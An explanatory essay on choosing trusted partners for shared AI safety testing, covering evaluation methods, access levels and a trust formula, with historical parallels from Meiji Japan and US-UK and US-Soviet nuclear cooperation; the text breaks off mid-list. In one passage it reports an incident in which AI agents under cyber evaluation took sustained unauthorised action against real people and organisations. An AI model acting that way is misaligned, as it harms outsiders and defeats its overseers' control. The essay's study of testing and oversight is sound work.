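# How states and companies choose trusted partners for shared AI safety testing

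## What partners share when they test an AI model, and what they must trust

In shared safety testing, two or more states or companies share access, methods or results when they evaluate an AI model. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The practice grew after November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Other governments have founded similar bodies, and an international network links them.

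A partner who tests a model learns things about it, or about how to attack it, that could cause harm if leaked. A government or company that wants help with testing therefore has to decide who gets access and how much.

### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name, describes four methods. Automated tests give the model many questions or tasks, and a second model grades the answers against rubrics that human experts wrote. Agent evaluations use software that gives the model tools and lets it work through long tasks. In one common format, the agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes scoring easy. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous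 help from the model or break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The evaluations cover subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act on its own.

Some methods take considerably more resources than others, so the institute planned to start with the lightest ones and go deeper only after a worrying result. It estimated that a light, automated round would take one to two weeks, including the report, and that a full round with red teaming would take several weeks. Developers often allow less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice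 for general-purpose AI. They also note that outside evaluators of two 2025 models from the American company Anthropic got about a week, which is the minimum the institute estimated for a light round.

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and attackers, which private testers mostly lack. They do not certify that a model is safe; UK AISI considered the science too immature for that. They also cannot count on getting access to models. Anthropic declined to submit a new model to UK AISI in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

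### Five levels of sharing

Published methods carry the least risk, because they show a partner how the tests work without giving it anything secret to leak. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and announced in June 2026 that it was releasing more of its research software. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists testing standards, testing software and definitions of an "AI incident" among the things that institutes can share at very low risk.

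They expect institutes to be more careful about sharing elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting the best performance out of a model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that a technique that helps testers measure what a model can do can also help a rival improve its own model. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. Even a simple test that scores a dangerous skill gives anyone trying to build that skill a way to measure progress.

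Test results show a partner what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, which is valuable to a government that has no access to the model. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. The harm from a leak depends on how detailed the results are. An attacker learns little from a score, but Charnock and colleagues warn that full transcripts may contain facts about specific pathogens or working ways around a safeguard. Even if nothing leaks, Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know that the results will be passed on.

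With ordinary query access, the partner sends the model prompts and reads its responses. Evaluators call this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most outside evaluations. Before release, it lets a partner find dangerous abilities in time to act on them. A leak at this level exposes an unreleased product or lets an outsider use it for a while, with the safeguards still on. The findings are limited because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and a refusal may hide an ability that a more skilled user would bring out.

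Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them. Some testers receive a version without one or both of these safeguards. This lets them distinguish what the model refuses to do from what it cannot do, and get much closer to the upper limit of what it could do for a criminal. But this version would also be useful to a criminal, who could gain access with a stolen password. The taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues still classes this as black-box access, since the tester sees only outputs. The usual access labels describe how far a tester can see into a model and don't measure how much damage the tester could do with it.

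Some testers also get a limited view of the model's internals, or permission to train it further on their own data. This grey-box access improves the estimates, but it can also reveal trade secrets, because a skilled analyst can work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word.

The model's weights are the last and riskiest thing to share. They are the numbers that training produces, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A partner that has the weights can study nearly everything about the model, but it can also study a great deal without them if the developer lets it examine the model's inner workings through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. Both arrangements are called "white-box access". Charnock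 and colleagues use the term for full access to internal activity, while *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also includes the weights, so two governments that agreed on "white-box access" could easily have agreed to different things.

All this applies to closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so when the AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, neither had to keep the model itself secret. They may still have needed to protect their methods and detailed findings.

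### Three things to trust, and four reasons to do so

Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, list seven security risks of outside access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the test. The last three can happen even when a partner means no harm. The study focused on private evaluators, but the risks apply equally to a foreign institute.

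It helps to judge a partner's competence, intentions and ability to keep secrets separately. A well-meaning partner with little expertise can report that a dangerous model is safe. A skilled rival may produce excellent results and use them against the country that shared the model. A friendly, skilled institute with poor computer security may have its partners' secrets stolen. Adan and colleagues likewise list weak expertise, weak cybersecurity and rivalry as separate obstacles to admitting new countries.

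A partner trusted to keep secrets must also be able to contain the model it tests. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts that on 28 July, during a routine cyber evaluation, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, and agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the institute changed its procedures afterwards. This happened at an institute with one of the largest evaluation teams in the world and no evident wish to harm anybody.

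Why would anyone extend trust of any of these kinds? There are four grounds for trust, that is, reasons for accepting a partner:

- Shared values or alliance: Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share methods for national-security tests only where their countries already exchange intelligence.
- Past conduct: in the late 1980s, Soviet withdrawals from Europe persuaded American sceptics that Moscow no longer wanted to expand.
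- Verified procedure: under the Open Skies Treaty, states let one another's unarmed aircraft survey their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and they may inspect the aircraft first.
- Usefulness: in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because both stood to gain from fewer accidents.

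The two arms-control examples come from Bucknall and colleagues. Usefulness differs from the rest because it is a reason to deal with a partner one does not otherwise trust.

Custom partly determines which of these grounds should count. A cooperative norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should treat one another when they work together. For example, partners may expect a tester who finds a flaw to tell the developer before anyone else. Such a norm can exist without a contract, though a contract may spell it out. Norms also govern admission, since partners may expect membership to be based on alliance or open to anyone who passes an inspection.

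### When sharing pays

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman (1982) treats the decision to trust as a bet. One of his examples is a London bank that committed £200,000 within minutes, based on a telephone call from a Norwegian shipowner whose ship was stuck in an Amsterdam yard. The bank could lose the money or gain future business, so it had to judge how likely the shipowner was to repay.

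The same reasoning works for a model. Suppose that sharing gains b when the partner keeps faith and costs l when it does not, and that p is the probability of good faith. Not sharing gains and costs nothing. Sharing then pays on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × l, which rearranges to p > l / (b + l).

Coleman writes the same rule as odds, with p/(1 − p) greater than the loss divided by the gain. If b = 2 and l = 8, the threshold is 8/10, so the owner should share only if good faith is more than 80% likely. If the owner restricts access enough to reduce l to 2, the threshold falls to 2/4, or 50%. The restriction makes it worth sharing with a partner who has a 70% chance of keeping faith, even though the partner is no more trustworthy than before.

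Controls on access can partly replace trust between partners. They include ordinary tools such as accounts that expire, logs of everything a tester does, and permissions that cover only the task. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds clean rooms, which are isolated environments for handling sensitive material, and clean teams, whose members see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

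However, restricting what testers see also reduces what they find. The threshold depends only on the ratio of l to b, so a restriction that shrinks both in the same proportion leaves the threshold unchanged. The figures below, invented like those above, show how quickly the advantage of restriction can disappear.

| Access | b | l | Threshold | Average result if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 8 | 0.80 | −1.0 |
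| Restricted, benefit intact | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.8 |
| Restricted, benefit halved | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.1 |
| Restricted, benefit quartered | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | −0.25 |

The real situation may be worse than the last row shows, because a shallow test can wrongly indicate that a dangerous model is safe. A developer who releases the model because of that result suffers a loss even if nothing leaked.

The four grounds for trust affect different terms in the formula. Alliance and past conduct raise p, while usefulness raises b. Verified procedure can raise p, by making cheating easier to catch, or lower l, by limiting what there is to steal. p combines the three things one has to trust, which are that the partner is competent, means well and will keep its secrets. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, p is only about 73%, which is below the 80% threshold even though the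 partner looks sound on each count.

In Coleman's rule, the truster estimates p by gathering information. The political scientist Kydd (2000) examines how states can change p in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. In his theory, trust is the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and cooperation needs a minimum level of that belief. States can reach this level through costly signals, which are gestures that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War, which were persuasive because a leader bent on expansion would not have made them.

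For AI testing, a comparable gesture might be to share one's own sensitive findings before asking for anyone else's. Restricted access lets partners who hardly trust each other run a first joint test, but Kydd's argument implies that good behavior when there is little to steal is weak evidence of what a partner would do with the model's weights.

That point concerns repeated dealings, which the simple formula ignores. A partner who expects further tests has a reason to act honestly now, which raises p. Another of Coleman's examples is a farmer who baled a stranger's hay before the rain and asked only for the cost of the petrol, presumably because he might need help himself one day. But a patient cheat will behave honestly until the gain from cheating is large enough.

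The formula also covers only two parties. In the shipowner's case, the Amsterdam bank paid out on the London bank's word, without knowing the shipowner. The London bank acted as guarantor and would have had to cover any loss. A developer whose results pass from one institute to another also relies on an intermediary's judgement, but usually has no guarantor who could repair the damage. The calculation also omits the people whom a leaked model might harm, unless somebody counts their losses in l.

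The possible loss, l, may be the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can say with any confidence how much harm a leak of a frontier model's weights would do. Coleman thought that the truster often knows the possible loss well and the probability badly, which is true of a bank loan but not of leaked weights. If b is 2 and l is somewhere from 2 to 18, the threshold is somewhere from 50% to 90%, so two governments that agree about a partner's character can still disagree about whether to let it in.

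## Who counted as an equal: Japan and the nineteenth-century standard of civilisation

Nineteenth-century European governments used a "standard of civilisation" to decide which foreign states to treat as equals. A state that met it could make treaties on equal terms and apply its own laws to foreigners on its soil. States that fell short had to accept terms that others dictated, and many became colonies. The standard conflated two of the grounds for trust described above, shared values and verified procedure. Japan set out to meet it and largely succeeded, but in 1919 the other powers still would not declare Japan an equal.

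### What the standard required

The main study is *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society* (1984) by the political scientist Gerrit Gong. Prott (1987), in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, a review of the book, sets out the five requirements that Gong found in the standard's most developed form. A civilised state:

- guaranteed life, dignity, property and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially to foreigners;
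- had a bureaucracy that could run the country with some efficiency, and some capacity to defend it;
- followed international law, including the laws of war, and kept courts and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike;
- maintained permanent channels for diplomacy;
- broadly conformed to the customs of "civilised" society, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of widows).

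An outsider could check much of this standard by visiting a court or reading a statute book, but a state met the last requirement only when the states already recognised as civilised found its customs acceptable. Gong calls the reasoning circular, since Europeans took their own norms as the measure and then judged countries with other norms uncivilised.

Barry Buzan's *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* points out that nobody ever codified the requirements, and that Europeans generally judged others by the forms of government then common in Europe. A government in Tokyo or Bangkok therefore could not look the requirements up, and Gong's list is a historian's reconstruction of a standard that could shift as Europe changed.

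The standard grew partly out of Western governments' wish to protect their citizens' lives, liberty and property in places whose law they did not trust, as Fidler (2001) explains in *The Return of the Standard of Civilization*. They did this through "capitulations", treaties that exempted Westerners from local courts and put them under the jurisdiction of their own consuls. The treaties also created pressure for reform inside the host country. Chinese merchants, for example, lobbied their government to change the legal system so that they could compete with Western traders. However, the governments that benefited from the exemption also decided when a country had reformed enough to end it, and they had little reason to do so quickly.

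### Treaty revision in Japan, 1858 to 1911

In 1858 Japan signed commercial treaties with the United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. The British treaty opened Hakodate, Kanagawa and Nagasaki to British trade in July 1859 and let British subjects travel within 25 miles of each port. British consuls used British law to try British subjects accused of crimes in Japan. The treaties also fixed Japan's import duties at low rates that Japan could not change on its own. Historians call these treaties unequal because Japanese people in London had no matching privileges.

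Ending the unequal treaties became one of the major tasks of the Meiji government, which took power in 1868. Shimazu (1995), in *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference*, describes how a mission of senior leaders toured twelve European countries and the United States from 1871 to 1873 to prepare to revise them. The leaders came home convinced that Japan had to modernise first. The government issued a penal code modelled on French law in 1880 and a constitution in 1889, and it drafted civil and commercial codes that took most of the 1890s to bring fully into force.

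Legal reform did not bring treaty revision quickly, and several attempts from 1878 onwards failed. In the 1880s two successive foreign ministers offered to seat foreign judges in Japanese courts for cases involving foreigners. Many Japanese saw this as another humiliation, and in 1889 a nationalist threw a bomb at the second minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, who lost a leg. The government dropped the plan.

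In a treaty signed in London on 16 July 1894, Britain finally agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan, but not for at least five years. In a separate note, Japan promised not to bring the treaty into force until the rest of its new legal codes were in operation. Foreign jurisdiction ended in July 1899, after the other powers had signed similar treaties. In 1911, Japan regained full control of its tariffs, which it had given up by treaty 53 years earlier.

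Historians disagree about how much of this Japan owed to its courts. Lai argues in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"* that the language of civilisation was so vague that it became a cover for power politics. On this account, Japan succeeded because it exploited the vagueness, while China was slower to see how the language was being used. Some people at the time held similar views. In *The Book of Tea* (1906), the writer Okakura Kakuzō remarked that Westerners had considered Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and civilised once it started killing on the battlefields of Manchuria.

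The timing is evidence against the crudest version of this view, because Britain signed before Japan defeated China, and even before the war began in 1894. The promise about the legal codes also suggests that British officials cared what kind of law their citizens would face. But Japan already had a modern army and navy by then, and the capacity for self-defence was part of the standard. A state could hardly meet the standard without becoming stronger, so we can't tell from Japan's success whether meeting the standard or being strong mattered more.

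Japan also used the same methods on Korea. In 1876, while still trying to end foreign consular courts on its own soil, it made Korea sign a treaty that exempted Japanese subjects there from Korean courts.

### The racial equality proposal of 1919

By the end of the First World War, Japan had beaten Russia and was formally allied with Britain. It ranked as one of the five great powers at the Paris Peace Conference, which was to found the League of Nations. According to minutes published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the delegates first resolved to admit every "civilised nation" that they could trust to support the League's aims. The finished covenant left out the word "civilised" but kept the test of reliability. Any fully self-governing state, dominion or colony could seek admission if it guaranteed that it would meet its international obligations.

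Japan asked for a clause on equality in the League's covenant. The first version, in February, would have committed members to give one another's nationals equal and just treatment, in law and in fact, whatever their race or nationality. After it failed, the Japanese delegates, Makino Nobuaki and Chinda Sutemi, spent two months negotiating with Britain's self-governing dominions. Australia's prime minister, William Hughes, feared that the clause would threaten his country's restrictions on non-white immigration, and he faced an election. He stormed out of a meeting on 25 March when the other dominion leaders accepted a compromise wording.

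The version that Makino put to the League of Nations Commission on 11 April 1919 no longer mentioned race. He asked only that the preamble endorse "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals". Lord Robert Cecil, for Britain, objected that the words would achieve nothing if they were vague, and would invite interference in the domestic affairs of member states if they had practical force. According to the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Documentary History*, he added that Japan's permanent seat on the League's Executive Council already made it fully equal to the other great powers. The Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, answered that a preamble would create no definite obligation, and that rejecting the principle once someone had raised it would cause bad feeling.

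Seventeen of the commission's nineteen members were present, and eleven voted in favour: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia. US President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, did not call for votes against. He ruled that the amendment had failed because it faced strong opposition and needed unanimous support. Makino and the French objected because the commission had chosen the League's seat by majority vote. Shimazu notes that Wilson was within his rights as chairman.

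She explains that Wilson ruled this way because he wanted the League above everything else and thought he needed British support to get it. Britain saw the proposal as an immigration matter, which it left to the dominions, and Australia would not change its position. By insisting on unanimity, Wilson could side with Britain without declaring American opposition. Hughes, who did not sit on the commission, had in effect blocked a text that most of its members supported.

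Shimazu found no discussion of a universal principle in the official Japanese record, although the episode is often told as Japan's stand for the equality of all races. The government wanted to secure its own place among the great powers and to win over Japanese sceptics of the League, and it went on discriminating against Koreans and Chinese. Hughes's suspicions about immigration also had some basis, because Makino and Chinda rejected a formula that left immigration laws alone when Smuts, the South African delegate, reported that Hughes might accept it.

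Even so, the outcome shows a weakness in the standard. Japan had the courts, codes, diplomats and army that Gong's list required, but its partners still refused to state in writing that it was an equal, partly because of race, which no reform could change. Shimazu thinks that Japan's doubts about the League, which the proposal brought into the open, help explain why Japan left it in 1933.

### Sovereign equality and the conditions that survived

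The United Nations Charter of 1945 included the equality that the League's founders had refused to put in writing. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". Sovereign equality means that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their power or form of government. A small dictatorship has the same right to its territory as a large democracy, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Charter also commits members to promote human rights without distinction of race, which goes well beyond the wording Makino had proposed without success in 1919.

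At first, this equality extended only to peoples who already had states. E-International Relations recounts that under the League's mandates and the UN's trusteeship system, the colonial powers offered their colonies eventual membership, but most people expected the colonies to need decades or even centuries to "modernise" first. In 1960 the General Assembly rejected that reasoning in Resolution 1514, which declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation must never be an excuse for delaying independence.

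Article 4 of the UN Charter still limits new membership to "peace-loving" states that accept the Charter's obligations and, in the organisation's judgement, are able and willing to carry them out. These conditions concern a state's conduct and competence rather than its culture. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to six, that these conditions were exhaustive, so a member could not make its vote on admission depend on anything else, such as the simultaneous admission of another state.

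Members of the United Nations still bargained over admission. To join, a state needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Soviet Union vetoed Japan's application in 1952, and Japan joined only in December 1956, after the two countries had restored diplomatic relations.

That veto is the largest exception to sovereign equality. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each block any substantive decision of the Council, and no amendment to the Charter takes effect unless all five ratify it. They have the veto because they were the leading victors of 1945, and they don't have to pass any test to keep it. The old vocabulary also survives in the statute of the International Court of Justice, which lists principles "recognized by civilized nations" among the sources of law, a phrase that Prott calls embarrassing.

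### Rawls's defence of graded standing

Sovereign equality gives a government that massacres its own people the same formal standing as one that doesn't. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls tried to justify distinguishing between them. He asks how a liberal society should deal with non-liberal ones, and whether it must treat them all alike.

Rawls counts both liberal peoples, which are constitutional democracies, and "decent" peoples as members in good standing. A decent people need not be democratic, but it must have no aggressive aims, respect basic human rights such as life, personal property and freedom from slavery, and consult the groups that make it up. Its judges must sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice. His invented example, Kazanistan, reserves high office for Muslims but tolerates other religions and hears their followers'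 complaints.

"Outlaw states" refuse to follow reasonable rules by waging aggressive war or violating basic human rights. The other peoples may condemn them, impose sanctions and, in grave cases, intervene by force. Rawls also describes societies too poor or disorganised to govern themselves well, which the other peoples have a duty to assist, and benevolent absolutisms, which respect most human rights but give their people no say.

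To justify the rules, he imagines representatives of liberal peoples choosing them without knowing how large, populous or powerful their own people is. They would choose familiar principles, including independence, equality, keeping treaties, non-intervention and respect for human rights. Representatives of decent peoples would choose the same principles in the same position. In his scheme, all peoples above a threshold therefore have equal standing. The threshold is much lower than the nineteenth-century one, since a people can meet it without adopting Western law or customs.

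Some liberals think Rawls's standard of decency is too low. In 1998, the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan objected to an earlier version of the theory, arguing that liberals who would never accept the denial of equal political rights at home should not accept it abroad as a matter of principle. Rawls replies that a decent people has institutions that deserve respect, and that withholding respect would wound its members, breed resentment and make reform from within less likely. The Japanese reaction to 1919 lends some support to his reply, although Japan's rule in Korea would hardly have met his definition of decency.

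Other critics object that liberals both set the standard and judge who fails it. Rawls answers that the rules require of other societies only what they can reasonably accept as equals. This is less convincing than his first reply. He defines a decent people himself, so its agreement is unsurprising, and actual non-liberal governments have no part in the exercise.

Rawls has even more trouble with the question of who applies the labels. He acknowledges that the United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and he blames powerful interests that acted without the public's knowledge. That may be true, but it would not have lessened the harm to Chileans. His theory gives no one a practical way to treat a powerful democracy as an outlaw when it behaves like one.

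### Does a values test protect cooperation?

The first argument for a test is that groups ordinarily have entry requirements. Gong, quoted in E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies*, likens international society to a club that invites some people and not others. A merchant also had good reason to stay away from a country where he could not find out the law before he broke it. Values may also predict conduct. Rawls relies heavily on the finding that established democracies have rarely or never fought one another. If that holds, a government's political system is useful evidence about how it will behave as a partner.

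But the argument supports only requirements that predict how a partner will behave. Independent courts made foreign traders safer, but it is much harder to see how a ban on polygamy did. Skin colour had nothing to do with whether Japan would keep a treaty. Each irrelevant requirement excludes partners who would have kept their commitments and gives existing members another excuse to delay admitting new ones.

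Fidler argues that the standard returned after the Cold War, as governments, international organisations and campaign groups used international law to spread a liberal model of the state and the market. Gong had already suggested human rights and modernity as possible successors. Human rights law resembles the old standard in that outsiders judge how a government treats the people under its rule. But the old standard chiefly protected Western visitors, while human rights law protects a country's own inhabitants, who may well want outsiders to insist on it.

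A test is harder to abuse when the parties write down its conditions in advance. In 1894 Britain and Japan tied the end of consular courts to particular law codes and a minimum period, and Britain gave up its jurisdiction on schedule once Japan had met those terms. In 1919 nobody had specified what Japan still had to do to be accepted as an equal, so it had no way to meet the standard. Written conditions still have to be applied honestly. Article 4 of the UN Charter states the terms for membership, but Japan waited four years to be admitted because the Soviet Union, which could veto its application, had a separate dispute with it.

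## Nuclear weapons: how an ally and then a rival became testing partners

In 1958 the US Congress set legal conditions for sharing the designs of American nuclear weapons with other countries. A partner had to be an ally that had already made real progress towards building its own bombs. Only Britain qualified. It had helped to develop the first atomic bomb but had then been shut out for twelve years. Thirty years later, while the United States and the Soviet Union still aimed missiles at each other, their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

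### The wartime partnership and the McMahon Act

Britain had its own atomic bomb project early in the Second World War. In August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged it with the Manhattan Project, the much larger American effort. Neither country was to use the bomb against others, or share information about it with them, without the other's consent. Many of Britain's best physicists moved to the United States to work on the joint project. In September 1944, the two leaders signed a second agreement that extended the cooperation into peacetime.

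Very few people knew of these promises. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British representative raised the 1944 paper two months later, the Americans could not find their copy. Congress had never seen the Quebec Agreement. In July 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act made it a crime to give "restricted data" about nuclear weapons to any foreign country, including Britain, with death as the maximum penalty. While Congress was debating the bill, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union.

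The alliance was therefore not enough to keep the exchange going, and for some years Britain had to offer the Americans things they needed. In January 1948 it let them have uranium ore it had stockpiled under a wartime arrangement and gave up its right to be consulted before they used the bomb. In return it got a limited exchange of technical information.

In 1949 American officials offered to make American bombs available to Britain if it cut back its own programme. The British refused to depend on another country for such a weapon and made a counter-offer, which several senior Americans opposed. In February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He had given the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had accepted him because Britain vouched for him. Britain was in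 the position of the London bank in Coleman's example, except that no guarantor could compensate for this loss. The talks collapsed after the arrest. In 1951 the diplomat Donald Maclean, who had sat on the committee that coordinated the two countries' atomic work, fled to Moscow.

People in Washington doubted that the British government could keep secrets, though few thought it meant harm or that its physicists were incompetent. When Britain asked in 1951 to test its first bomb in Nevada, President Truman would agree only if Americans ran the test and a few selected British scientists took part. Britain would have had to share its data without seeing American data in return. It instead tested the bomb off the coast of Western Australia in October 1952.

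### Why the partner had to have its own bombs

That test did little to change American minds. A month later, the United States tested the first true thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, which put Britain years behind again. Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954, and a 1955 agreement covered some military information but no weapon designs. In 1956 President Eisenhower had to withdraw an offer of submarine reactor technology, partly because members of Congress doubted that British security met the required standard.

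Two events in the autumn of 1957 improved Britain's position. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocking Americans who had assumed their country was ahead. On 8 November, after disappointing results earlier in the year, Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear bomb at Christmas Island in the Pacific. Britain carried out larger and more advanced tests in 1958.

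Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower six days after Sputnik to propose that the two countries pool their resources, and in late October Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Both happened before the successful British test, so fear of the Soviet Union started the reconciliation. Eisenhower wanted freedom to cooperate with all of America's NATO allies, but Congress, worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, limited exchanges of weapon designs to countries with weapons programmes of their own.

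The provision, which Eisenhower signed on 2 July 1958, is still in force in the section of the U.S. Code on international cooperation. It allows the exchange of information about atomic weapons only if:

- the other nation "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons";
- it needs the information to improve its ability to design, develop or make them;
- it is contributing substantially to mutual defence under an international arrangement with the United States;
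- the President determines that the exchange will promote American security without posing an "unreasonable risk" to it.

The congressional committee responsible for atomic energy held that a country had made "substantial progress" only if it could make a variety of weapons in its own facilities, so testing a few bombs was not enough.

The condition made capability a reason for trust, although having a large bomb programme does not make a country more honest. Capability did change how much the United States could lose or gain by sharing. Britain could already build hydrogen bombs, so American designs would not create a new nuclear power, and a leak to Moscow seemed less serious once the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead. Britain also had designs to offer in exchange. In the formula given earlier, l had fallen and b had risen, so Congress could approve the exchange without thinking any better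 of British security.

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the law changed. At their first meeting, in Washington that August, the Americans described nine of their weapons and the British described seven. The US Atomic Energy Commission then told Congress that some of the British advances would benefit the United States. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that Britain had gained two years of knowledge.

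A capability test also gives a country a reason to build what its partners want to keep rare. Other NATO members received much less than Britain. By 1961 West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy had agreements covering areas such as training and defence planning. France had tested its own bomb in February 1960, yet the agreement proposed for it was described at a 1961 U.S. congressional hearing as similar to theirs, and France went on building its weapons alone.

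Competence can also be hard to judge from outside. A reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire on 10 October 1957, days before Macmillan left for Washington. He feared the official report would make British engineers look incompetent and help the opponents of cooperation, so he had the extra copies and the printers' type destroyed.

The current text of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 2024) also requires a partner to guarantee that it will not pass restricted data to unauthorised people or beyond its own control without American consent. Congress has sixty days of continuous session to block a proposed military agreement by joint resolution. This corrects the weakness of 1943, when two leaders made promises without the legislature's knowledge. However, a partner's guarantee would not have stopped a spy like Fuchs.

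### Twenty-four British tests in Nevada

Under the 1958 agreement, Britain eventually gained access to the test site that it had failed to get on acceptable terms in 1951. It carried out 24 underground nuclear tests in Nevada between 1 March 1962 and 26 November 1991. The US President had to approve each one.

British scientists brought the nuclear device and the instruments to measure its performance. The Americans supplied almost everything else, including the canister that held the device and the cables that carried the data, and they remained responsible for safety. Both countries received the results. A joint working group had to make British instruments work with American recording equipment, and the two American weapons laboratories had different procedures. A test in September 1964 failed because of a faulty American-made part, and Britain had to repeat it a year later.

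The arrangement made Britain less independent. Britain closed its Australian test site in 1967, so when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, Britain had nowhere left to test. It also came to rely on American missiles, materials and parts for its nuclear force.

The two governments have steadily extended the partnership. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, reports in *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) that the latest amendment removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment. Critics think such a close partnership harms everyone outside it. Seven members of the British Parliament objected that the extension violated both countries' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear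 Cooperation Pact*.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The Soviet Union was a rival, and the United States had no intention of sharing weapon designs with it. The two countries wanted only a way to check that both were keeping to a limit on the size of their nuclear tests.

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither ratified it for sixteen years, though both said they would respect the limit. The main obstacle was how to measure the yield of the other country's tests.

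Until then, each side had relied on seismometers thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and a larger explosion produces larger waves. Seismologists relate the two with a formula of the form

m = c + k × log₁₀(Y),

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and c and k are constants that have to be estimated. The constant c depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. The old, hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, carries the waves better than the rock at the American site in Nevada, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. With k at about 0.75, an analyst who set c too low by 0.3 would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 375. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet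 Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought that the apparent excess came from the rock.

The American government wanted to measure Soviet tests from close by, with a system called CORRTEX. Its operators lower a cable into a hole typically about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb goes off, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the end nearest the explosion. An instrument on the surface sends rapid electrical pulses down the cable, and each pulse bounces back from the point where the cable is crushed. The time it takes to return shows how much cable is left. From a few thousandths of a second of readings, scientists can work out how fast the shock wave moved and, if they know the properties of the rock, how much energy the explosion released.

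The Soviet Union thought seismic measurement was good enough. In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva, and the two sides decided to try the methods on real explosions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* describes the plan as one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with both sides measuring the yield on site. The foreign ministers announced the idea in December 1987, and the governments concluded the agreement in May 1988, according to the documents collected in the centre's *Joint Verification Experiment*.

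The experiment went as follows:

1. In January 1988, experts from each country visited the other's test site to see what equipment they would need.
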